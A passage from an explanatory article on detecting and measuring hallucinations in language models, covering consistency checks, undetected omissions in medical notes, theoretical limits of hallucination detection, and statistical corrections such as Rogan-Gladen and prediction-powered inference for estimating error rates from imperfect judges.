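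An experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives some idea of how many errors pass a consistency check in fairly recent models. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they didn't. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of all questions to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, but only from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a third of the errors therefore remained for the first three models, and two thirds for Claude. Some of these will be misconceptions, but others could be guesses that matched by chance or mistakes in SimpleQA's own answers. The check also lowered Gemini's share of correct answers by 10 percentage points.

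If a leaflet misprints a dose and a summary repeats it, the summary passes a source check because it matches the leaflet. Sampling more summaries doesn't help, since the leaflet is in the prompt and each summary will probably repeat its figure. A judge model instructed to compare the summary with the leaflet will also pass it. One instructed to assess whether the dose is safe might flag the error, if its training data covered the medicine. Searching for the manufacturer's current instructions would be more reliable, but if the error is in a company's private report, there may be no public page with the correct information.

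A gold answer helps catch the leaflet's dosage error only if the person who wrote the answer used another source. Someone who wrote a gold summary from the leaflet would also give the dose as "eight", and the evaluator would then mark a model wrong for correcting it to four.

### Missing evidence and recent events

When a model states a private person's birthday, a source check flags the date as unsupported. That is correct as a judgment of faithfulness, but it doesn't show whether the date is right. Neither does a search that finds nothing. Sampling the model several times helps only if the date varies between answers. A judge model has no better information, but comparing answers from several models can expose an invented detail. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three unrelated answers, all wrong.

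Nobody can write the correct date as a gold answer without asking the person, but an evaluator can make "unanswerable" the gold answer and penalise any date. This would catch unwarranted confidence, but it would also penalise correct guesses, so the result would not quite be a rate of false claims.

When a country changes prime minister, whether these methods catch an outdated answer depends mostly on how recent their information is. A newspaper from this week is enough to catch the error, whether the model received it as a source or the evaluator found it afterwards. Without it, a model trained before the change will probably name the former prime minister in every sample, with no sign of uncertainty in its internal states. A judge model with equally old training data will accept that name, and may reject the correct one when a model with web search gives it. An outdated gold answer can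 also lead an evaluator to accept the old name and reject the new one.

Some errors pass every check in the table. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model replies about mobile phones. Only the person who asked can tell that the reply is wrong, because it may be entirely true and may match a gold answer whose writer also assumed mobile phones.

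### Omissions

Leaving a warning out of a summary can do as much harm as inventing a fact, but an omission falls outside the usual definitions of hallucination because it isn't a false or unsupported claim. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that an omission leaves no words in the output for a detector to inspect. Splitting an answer into claims doesn't reveal a vital claim that is missing. Sampling could produce other summaries that include the warning, but SelfCheckGPT ignores content that appears only in the samples.

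Omissions are common in medical notes that software drafts from recorded consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites published audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. To test whether judges can find omissions, Fox and colleagues checked a set of notes against the transcripts and made faulty copies, each with one fact removed or one error added. They gave judges the transcript and a note.

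Eight versions of the judge differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information, whether the verdict was a score or yes-or-no, and whether the judge ran once or eight times. Depending on the version, the judge rated the faulty copy worse than the sound note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, and in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

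The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The table gives results for single notes, where the judge has no error-free copy for comparison.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict on support and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Average of eight scores for support and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
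| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed over 60% of the omissions. Some of the difference between methods may come from how much computation they used, because the eight simple designs gave their verdicts without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues tried a Gemini model that couldn't run without reasoning, a simple prompt flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 1% to 4% of sound ones. That is close to the result for separate checks, so it is too early to conclude that ordinary judges can't detect omissions. The available evidence suggests that doctors aren't much better. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, they caught a quarter to a third of omissions, about the same as for other errors.

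Comparing an output with a gold answer reveals the missing blood-thinner warning if the gold answer's writer included it. But when Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections, every note differed materially from its transcript. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Their standard is strict, since a good note can leave out some of what a patient mentions, but evaluators can't assume that a gold answer is complete.

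Measuring omissions also requires deciding which ones matter. Two leading models that graded the importance of the same details agreed at a kappa of only 0.177. With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.662 on a larger set. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) instead trains a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The program learns which sentences from patients' notes clinicians tend to include, then flags similar sentences that a new summary doesn't cover. This costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary and needs no gold answer for the new patient, but the program may also learn to overlook whatever clinicians usually leave out.

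Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary depends on a particular fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring how much the unchanged summary's probability under a language model changes. Replacing "blood thinners" with "antibiotics" in the leaflet should make a summary that mentions blood thinners much less probable, while a summary without the warning should be less affected. The evaluator must still choose which facts to test.

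### Whether detection is possible in principle

These failures could in principle disappear with better models. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector that learns only from true statements usually can't succeed, even with unlimited time and computing power.

In this setting, a "world" is a set $K$ of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds, but the real one isn't marked. An adversary gives it true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as every true statement eventually appears. The set $G$ contains everything the model under test might output, and the detector can check whether any given statement is in $G$. After each new statement, the detector outputs a guess about whether $G \subseteq K$, meaning that the model never outputs a falsehood. It succeeds if all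 its guesses are right from some point on, whichever world is real.

In a simple example of why this is hard, the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses sets of integers of this kind. The model under test outputs every statement.

The adversary holds back statement 1 and shows the others. The detector must eventually flag the model as hallucinating, because statement 1 may be false. The adversary then shows statement 1, holds back the next statement that hasn't yet appeared, and waits for the detector to flag the model again. If this continues forever, every statement appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinated. The detector has raised infinitely many false alarms because it can't distinguish a false statement from a true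 one that hasn't appeared yet.

The general theorem is that detection is possible exactly when a program could identify the real world from true statements alone. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when this can be done. Each possible world needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its true statements that aren't all true in any other possible world whose truths are a subset of its own. In the example, the world where everything is true has no tell-tale, because any finite set of statements also fits a world where some other statement is false. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that identification fails even for the collection of all regular languages, which are sets of strings that very simple machines can recognise.

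A program that has identified the real world can detect hallucinations by checking the model's outputs against it. To prove the converse, Karbasi and colleagues run a detector on each possible world as if a model had output all of that world's statements. They rule out worlds missing even one of the true statements seen so far, and use the detector to rule out worlds that contain falsehoods. The first world left on the list of possible worlds is eventually the real one.

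With labelled errors, detection becomes possible for any list of worlds. The detector receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label, and reports a hallucination when a statement labelled false is among the model's outputs. If the model has any false outputs, the detector will eventually receive the label for one of them.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, but the support is weak because the labelled statements amount to an unlimited, error-free set of gold answers, and the detector only looks up errors that someone has already labelled. A practical detector has to recognise new errors after seeing a limited number of examples, which can work quite well. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that two kinds of probe came close to their best performance on one benchmark with about 250 labelled examples, although another needed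 at least 500 to beat chance reliably. Real labels also contain mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that noisy labels made trained detectors worse, and that labels from language models made detectors based on language models look better than they were.

Karbasi and colleagues left open what happens with wrong labels or weaker feedback. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this for identification. The program sees pairs of statements, one true and one false, but isn't told which is which. If exactly one numbered statement is false, it appears in every correct pair, so the program can find it despite any finite number of incorrect pairs. A single mistake can defeat a program that sees only supposedly true statements, because an adversary can include the false one. If the number of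 incorrect pairs can grow without limit, however slowly, an adversary can make any two worlds indistinguishable.

These results don't rule out practical detection. The theorem about true statements doesn't cover a detector that can look up a particular claim, for example by searching the web. A reliable page that contradicts the claim shows the detector that it is false, as a labelled error would. If every search gave the right answer, the detector could check the model's outputs one by one. Real searches sometimes fail, and how often they do has to be measured.

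The theorem also counts a detector as successful only if it is right about everything the model might output. In the numbered example, at most one of infinitely many statements is false, so a detector that estimated the hallucination rate as zero would fail the theorem's test even though its estimate was almost exactly right. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector can tell if the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. Their positive result, on the other hand, puts no limit on how long a detector can take to become correct, so a detector that meets it could still take too long to be useful.

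### Generating answers and classifying them

The theory of Kalai and colleagues concerns why models make errors, and it is easy to mistake for a limit on detectors. They compare generating a valid statement with a classification task called "Is-It-Valid". Half the examples in this task are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are false statements chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier by accepting a statement if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Their theorem is

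$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a classifier, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution.

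Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are false, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It is wrong about the valid half of the examples, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

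A model that always replies "I don't know" avoids these errors. If the training text always gives a date, this model's $\delta$ is 1 and the bound no longer implies any errors. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", models that have had only pretraining. They give the example of a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise declines to reply.

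The inequality concerns the model's own classification errors, so it doesn't limit a separate detector, which may make far fewer errors if it has web access or labelled examples. It also doesn't guarantee that a good model can detect its own mistakes. If a calibrated model generates errors 4% of the time and valid statements are rare, the theorem implies that it misclassifies at most about 2% of the examples in the classification task. But the false examples in that task are random, whereas a detector has to find the errors a model actually makes, which are often statements to which the model assigns high probability.

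The main result also doesn't cover shared misconceptions, because the theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the text does contain errors. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treats anything in the distribution of training documents as a fact, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. Under that definition, a model that learned the 24-hour rule from those documents would not be hallucinating when it repeated the rule.

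Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the theory because they think hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They argue that a transformer models associations between words rather than facts, must always produce some continuation, and has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. They mainly dispute the claim that tests reward guessing, and say little about the separate argument about pretraining.

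A high probability doesn't establish truth, but the claim about abstention is too strong, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini because it abstained more, and that four leading models abstained more often when the prompt offered a larger reward for abstaining. The models were still overconfident. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three times the reward for a right one, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

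Ackermann and Emanuilov propose an external check called a Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks the answer if a claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This supports checking claims against outside evidence, but the check is only as reliable as the store and will pass the misprinted dose if the store contains it.

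## From flagged answers to an error rate

An imperfect detector can still yield an accurate hallucination rate if someone has measured how often it makes each kind of mistake. The share of answers it flags is not itself that rate. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers contained a hallucination, but the detector flagged 170. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, since the share of people who test positive for a disease differs from the share who have it.

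### Why the flagged share misleads

Consider a detector with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.96. It catches three quarters of hallucinations and wrongly flags 4% of sound answers. Let $h$ be the true hallucination rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Correct flags then make up $sh$ of all answers, and false alarms make up $(1-c)(1-h)$. The share of flags that are right is

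$$\text{precision} = \frac{sh}{sh + (1-c)(1-h)}$$

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for medical tests, where precision is called positive predictive value. The table applies the formula to this detector at different true rates.

| True hallucination rate | Share of answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
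| 1% | 4.7% | 16% |
| 5.6% | 8.0% | 53% |
| 20% | 18.2% | 82% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 95% |

As in the earlier case, most flags are false alarms when hallucinations are rare. The flagged share overstates the true hallucination rate when that rate is below 13.8% and understates it when the rate is higher. At 13.8%, false alarms and missed hallucinations cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this crossover point for judge models in general.

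The flagged share also understates progress. If a model's true hallucination rate falls from 5.6% to 1%, an 82% reduction, the flagged share falls by only 41%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The flagged share $f$ is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

$$f = sh + (1-c)(1-h) = h(s + c - 1) + (1 - c)$$

Subtracting $1-c$ from both sides and dividing by $s+c-1$ gives

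$$h = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and it is now named after them.

Suppose the detector flags 8% of a model's answers. If it flags 75% of answers that contain a hallucination and leaves 96% of sound answers unflagged, the true hallucination rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04/0.71, or about 5.6%. Out of 100,000 answers, about 5,634 contain a hallucination, and the detector flags 4,225 of them. It also flags 3,775 of the 94,366 sound answers, so only about 53% of its 8,000 flags are correct.

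Suppose the detector also flags 8% of a second model's answers, but its sensitivity to that model's errors is only 0.60, perhaps because those errors are more plausible. The second model's true rate is then 0.04/0.56, or 7.1%, about a quarter higher than the first model's despite the identical flagged share. Sensitivity differs between models in practice. In the solar-cell test, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted one system's wrong answers about four times as often as it accepted wrong answers overall.

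The denominator $s + c - 1$ is Youden's J, a common summary of how good a test is. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often. When J is 0, the flags carry no information and the formula has no solution. A small J magnifies errors in the other inputs. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1.4 points when J is 0.71 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

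At low hallucination rates, the estimate depends mostly on the specificity. If the specificity in the example is really 0.97, the true rate is 6.9%, and if it is 0.94, the true rate is 2.9%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.70 raises the estimate only to 6.1%.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example that shows how uncertain a corrected rate can be. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of uninfected people in the earlier study. With no false positives among those 32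 people, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero.

The estimate is negative whenever the detector flags fewer answers than the number of false alarms it is assumed to raise. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, people had labelled only three titles as missing, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses an AI classifier to find similar comments among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. The classifier's specificity was 91/94, so any flagged share below 3.2% would give a negative rate, which the study replaces with zero. Such a zero means that the data can't distinguish the true rate from zero, and it needs a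 confidence interval to make that clear.

### Prediction-powered inference

In the other main approach, an automatic grader marks a large sample of answers and people label a small random part of it. The average difference between the two sets of labels on that part is then used to correct the error rate calculated from the grader's labels, so there is no need to estimate the grader's sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this as a general statistical method that gives valid confidence intervals however bad the automatic predictions are.

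Let $f$ be the share of the large sample that the grader flags. For each of the $n$ answers that people also labelled, let $y_j$ be 1 if people found a hallucination and $g_j$ be 1 if the grader flagged it. The estimate is

$$\hat{h} = f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - g_j)$$

Suppose the grader marks 100,000 answers and flags 8.0% of them. People label 500 of these answers, chosen at random, and find hallucinations in 30 (6.0%), while the grader flags 42 of the same 500 (8.4%). The grader's rate is 2.4 percentage points too high on this sample, so the estimated hallucination rate for all 100,000 answers is 8.0% − 2.4% = 5.6%.

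The correction works because the grader's average bias on a random sample should be roughly the same as its average bias on the full set of answers. This holds whatever causes the grader's errors, and even if it errs more on some subjects than on others, as long as the 500 answers contain those subjects in their usual proportions.

### How precise the estimates are

To compute a confidence interval for this estimate, we also need to know how often the grader and the people disagree about the same answer. The invented counts below fit the totals above and give a sensitivity and specificity close to the earlier 0.75 and 0.96.

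| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find a hallucination | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| People find none | 19 | 451 | 470 |
| Total | 42 | 458 | 500 |

Assume that the 500 answers are a random sample, that the people's labels are correct, that the answers are independent of one another, and that the samples are large enough for the usual normal approximation. The difference $y_j - g_j$ is 1 for 7 answers, −1 for 19 and 0 for the rest. Its average is −0.024, and its variance is 26/500 − 0.024² = 0.0514. The variance of the estimate combines the uncertainty from both samples:

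$$\text{Var}(\hat{h}) \approx \frac{f(1-f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-g)}{n} = \frac{0.0736}{100{,}000} + \frac{0.0514}{500} \approx 0.000104$$

This treats the two samples as separate, which makes almost no difference when one is 200 times larger than the other. The square root is 0.0102, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 5.6% ± 2.0 points, or 3.6% to 7.6%.

The 500 human labels alone give an error rate of 6.0%, with a variance of 0.06 × 0.94/500 and an interval of ± 2.1 points. Adding the 100,000 automatic grades barely narrows the interval, by about as much as 45 more human labels would.

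A small change to the method does better. The basic version applies the grader's information at full strength, including its noise, and a weight $\lambda$ can reduce it:

$$\hat{h}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda(f - \bar{g})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ and $\bar{g}$ are the shares of the 500 answers that people and the grader flagged. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased. The best weight is roughly the covariance of the human and grader labels divided by the variance of the grader labels. Here it is 0.53, so the estimate becomes 6.0% + 0.53 × (8.0% − 8.4%) = 5.8%, and the automatic grades add as much precision as about 310 extra human labels would. Papers call this version PPI++.

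The table compares all the options on the same data. The Rogan-Gladen row uses the sensitivity (23/30) and specificity (451/470) from the 500 labels, and its interval accounts for the uncertainty in both.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 automatic grades, uncorrected | 8.0% | 7.8% to 8.2% |
| 500 human labels alone | 6.0% | 3.9% to 8.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.6% | 3.6% to 7.6% |
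| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 5.8% | 4.2% to 7.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 5.4% | 2.9% to 8.0% |

The uncorrected grades have by far the narrowest interval, but it is around the wrong value, 8.0%. Grading more answers reduces sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of answers, but it doesn't reduce bias, which is a tendency to err in one direction. Grading ten million answers would shrink the top interval to a few hundredths of a percentage point, still around 8.0%.

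Careful human labels have little bias, but each one is expensive, so samples are small and sampling error is large. Still, a small human sample can be more accurate than a biased grader. About 90 human labels have a standard error of 2.4 points, which equals the grader's bias in the example, and they cost about $48 at the earlier price of $16 an hour and two minutes per label. An interval of ± 0.5 points would take about 8,700 human labels, or $4,600. With the automatic grades and the best weight, the same interval would take about 5,500 human labels, saving roughly $1,700.

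These intervals assume that claims are independent and that people's labels are correct, but both assumptions often fail. One misunderstanding can produce several false claims in the same answer, so 500 claims from 50 answers contain less information than 500 claims from 500 answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments when it computes its intervals. If annotators wrongly flag 2% of sound answers, every method in the table except the top one overestimates the error rate by nearly two points, and the interval doesn't account for this bias.

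### How many human labels to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning the number of human labels. If an evaluator would need $n^*$ human labels to reach the desired precision without an automatic grader, they still need at least $n^*(1-R^2)$ with one, however many answers it grades. Here $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. For example, if $n^*$ is 200 and $R^2$ is 0.70, the minimum is 60 human labels, and 65 are enough with 2,000 automatic grades. The evaluator has to estimate $R^2$ from a pilot study first, and an overestimate leads to too few labels.

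An $R^2$ of 0.70 is high for detecting hallucinations. For yes-or-no verdicts,

$$R^2 = \frac{h(1-h)(s+c-1)^2}{f(1-f)}$$

so it depends on the hallucination rate as well as on the detector. With a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.96, $R^2$ is 0.53 when half of all answers contain a hallucination, but only 0.11 when 1% do. The better a model gets, the less the same detector helps to measure its remaining errors.

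Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that a judge is worth using if $R^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The 500 labels in the example give an $R^2$ of 0.39. Arawjo's software does not compute statistics from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare errors, since 15 answers with a true hallucination rate of 5.6% will contain less than one hallucination on average.

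People can label some kinds of answer at a higher rate than others, provided the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. In one of Kim's examples, a judge marks 500 items of a kind it predicts well ($R^2$ = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly ($R^2$ = 0.3). In the most efficient design, people label 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. The savings over an even split are modest: 12.9% in the most favourable case Kim reports, and barely 2% when the difference in $R^2$ is moderate.

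Lee and colleagues report a more encouraging figure for the Rogan-Gladen correction, but it comes from an unusual case. Their judge catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones. When it passes 30% of all answers, they report that about 200 labels narrow the interval for the model's accuracy to less than 10 percentage points. But this judge would also pass 30% of answers if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero, and the method cuts off the half of the interval below zero. If the judge passes 50% of answers instead, the same formula with 200 labels gives an interval about 21 points wide.

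They also examine when the correction beats simply counting the human labels. With a very large automatically graded sample and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, it does so only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Most hallucination rates are hopefully below 17%, where the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone. Choosing more of the labelled answers from the type that causes most of the uncertainty can help. In tests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, none of the seven judges was good enough for the correction to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

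Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also tested both methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 votes) as human labels. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate over another were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. With Rogan-Gladen they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is close to useless. The uncorrected judges' intervals were narrow, but in several cases they missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits.

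PPI++ clearly did best in that comparison, but the human votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points by the ordinary formula. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted people's preferences too poorly to add anything. Preferences are a matter of taste, so a judge should do better on factual errors.

A judge can also be too weak for the model under test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This seriously limits the use of older models to judge new ones. It matters less for a grader with web search or the source document, because such a grader may be more accurate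 than the model that wrote the answer.

A judge's raw scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on a share $r$ of answers can be biased by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. The grader in the example agrees with people on 474 of 500 answers, or 94.8%, so its bias could have been up to 5.2 points, nearly as large as the hallucination rate. Agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee the correct ranking of models that differ by one or two points. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw numerical judge scores were most likely to give false positives when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge's scores have little noise, so even a small bias can look like a real difference.

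### Calibration data from somewhere else

The labelled answers used to correct a detector are called a calibration sample. In the cases so far, this sample was drawn at random from the answers under study. Evaluators often reuse old labels instead, such as those from a benchmark, and the two corrections then fail in different ways.

Suppose the labels come from a difficult benchmark on which 30% of answers contain a hallucination. The detector still has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.96, so it flags 25.3% of the answers, which is 4.7 points too low. In live use it flags 8.0%. Prediction-powered inference adds the 4.7 points and gives 12.7%, more than twice the true rate of 5.6%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 5.6%, because the sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

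The advantage disappears if sensitivity and specificity change, which they probably will if the benchmark's errors are easier or harder to spot than those in live use. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when an evaluator reuses one model's calibration labels for another. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the questions came from the maths and biology parts of the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

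| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind Qwen, and the true difference was well outside the interval. This estimate was worse than the uncorrected one. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right but overstated the difference.

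Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before sharing labels. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still found a gap in maths between two models that were practically tied. Sharing labels also helps less once an evaluator has enough from each model to run the check.

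Comparing two models takes many labels when each model's answers are labeled separately. For the two invented models with true rates of 5.6% and 7.1%, an evaluator using only human labels would need about 2,000 per model before a typical 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects the difference between two experimental conditions using 48 labelled answers per condition, and gets an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points. More labels from the same source would narrow the interval, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the scorer errs equally often on the calibration answers and on the answers under study. The dependable remedy is to draw the labels at random from each model's live answers, and to draw new ones when the model or its users change. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for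 Large Language Models* that old calibration guarantees may no longer hold after such a change.

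## Why benchmark scores and measurements on real conversations disagree

Even a perfectly corrected hallucination rate applies only to the kind of questions used to measure it. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and reported that the model's claims were more accurate than its predecessor's in a test based on real ChatGPT conversations. The same day, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. Both results can be true because they are shares of different things and come from different questions.

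### Benchmarks, replayed conversations and live use

A fixed benchmark puts the same questions to every model, while online monitoring scores the answers that users actually receive. Many of the figures that AI companies publish come from a third method, in which an evaluator takes a stored conversation, has a new model write the next reply and grades that reply. The prompt is real, but the evaluation is offline because no user sees the reply. All results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, are offline unless OpenAI notes otherwise.

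| | Fixed benchmark | Replayed conversations | Live answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The benchmark's makers choose them | Past users' prompts, either typical or selected | Whatever users ask now |
| Target | Performance on those questions | How a model would have answered past prompts | The error rate in current use |
| Usual unit | One short answer | Claims and responses | Claims and responses |
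| Denominator | A fixed number of questions, or some part of them | Fixed for responses, but varies for claims | Varies with traffic and answer length |
| Repeatability | High while questions and grading stay the same | High, but only for whoever holds the prompts | Low, because the questions keep changing |
| Privacy | No user data | Stored conversations without identifying details | Access to current conversations |
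| Leaks | Public questions can end up in training data | Outsiders can't see the prompts, but the developer could train on them | New questions can't leak in advance |

Replaying old conversations with a new model doesn't fully reproduce real use. A user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote, so if the user asked the old model to expand on its second point, the new model has to expand on a point it might never have made. Removing identifying details protects users, but it can also remove context that a grader needs to check a claim. People may also ask harder questions as models improve, so a new model could do better on every old prompt while the error rate in live use stays the same.

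### What OpenAI measured for GPT-5

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a grading model to look for factual errors in replies to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. Both the grader and the models being tested could search the web. OpenAI then ran two tests on public questions. One used the long-answer prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with OpenAI's o3 as the grader, and the other used SimpleQA. The table compares GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, the model it replaced.

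| Prompts | Web search | Change from o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Representative conversations | On | 65% lower share of false claims, and 78% fewer responses with a major error |
| LongFact and FActScore | On and off | Less than a fifth as many factual errors |
| SimpleQA | Off | Wrong answers fell from 46% to 40% of questions |

In one document, a company compared the same two models and reported improvements ranging from 13% on SimpleQA to over 80% on the long-answer prompts. A likely reason for the gap is that a model writing a biography can leave out a doubtful date, while a SimpleQA question asks only for the date. SimpleQA also consists of questions that at least one older OpenAI model got wrong. Web search can't explain the gap, because the long-answer result also held with search off.

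The figures for representative conversations also use different definitions of an error. The 65% figure covers both minor and major errors, while the 78% figure covers only major ones, so the difference between them doesn't show how errors cluster within responses.

All the figures for representative conversations depend on the grader. To check it, people independently judged claims it had extracted and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed, which gave the company confidence in using it. This finding is plausible, since a program can open more web pages than a human annotator, but it doesn't establish that the error rate the grader reports is accurate.

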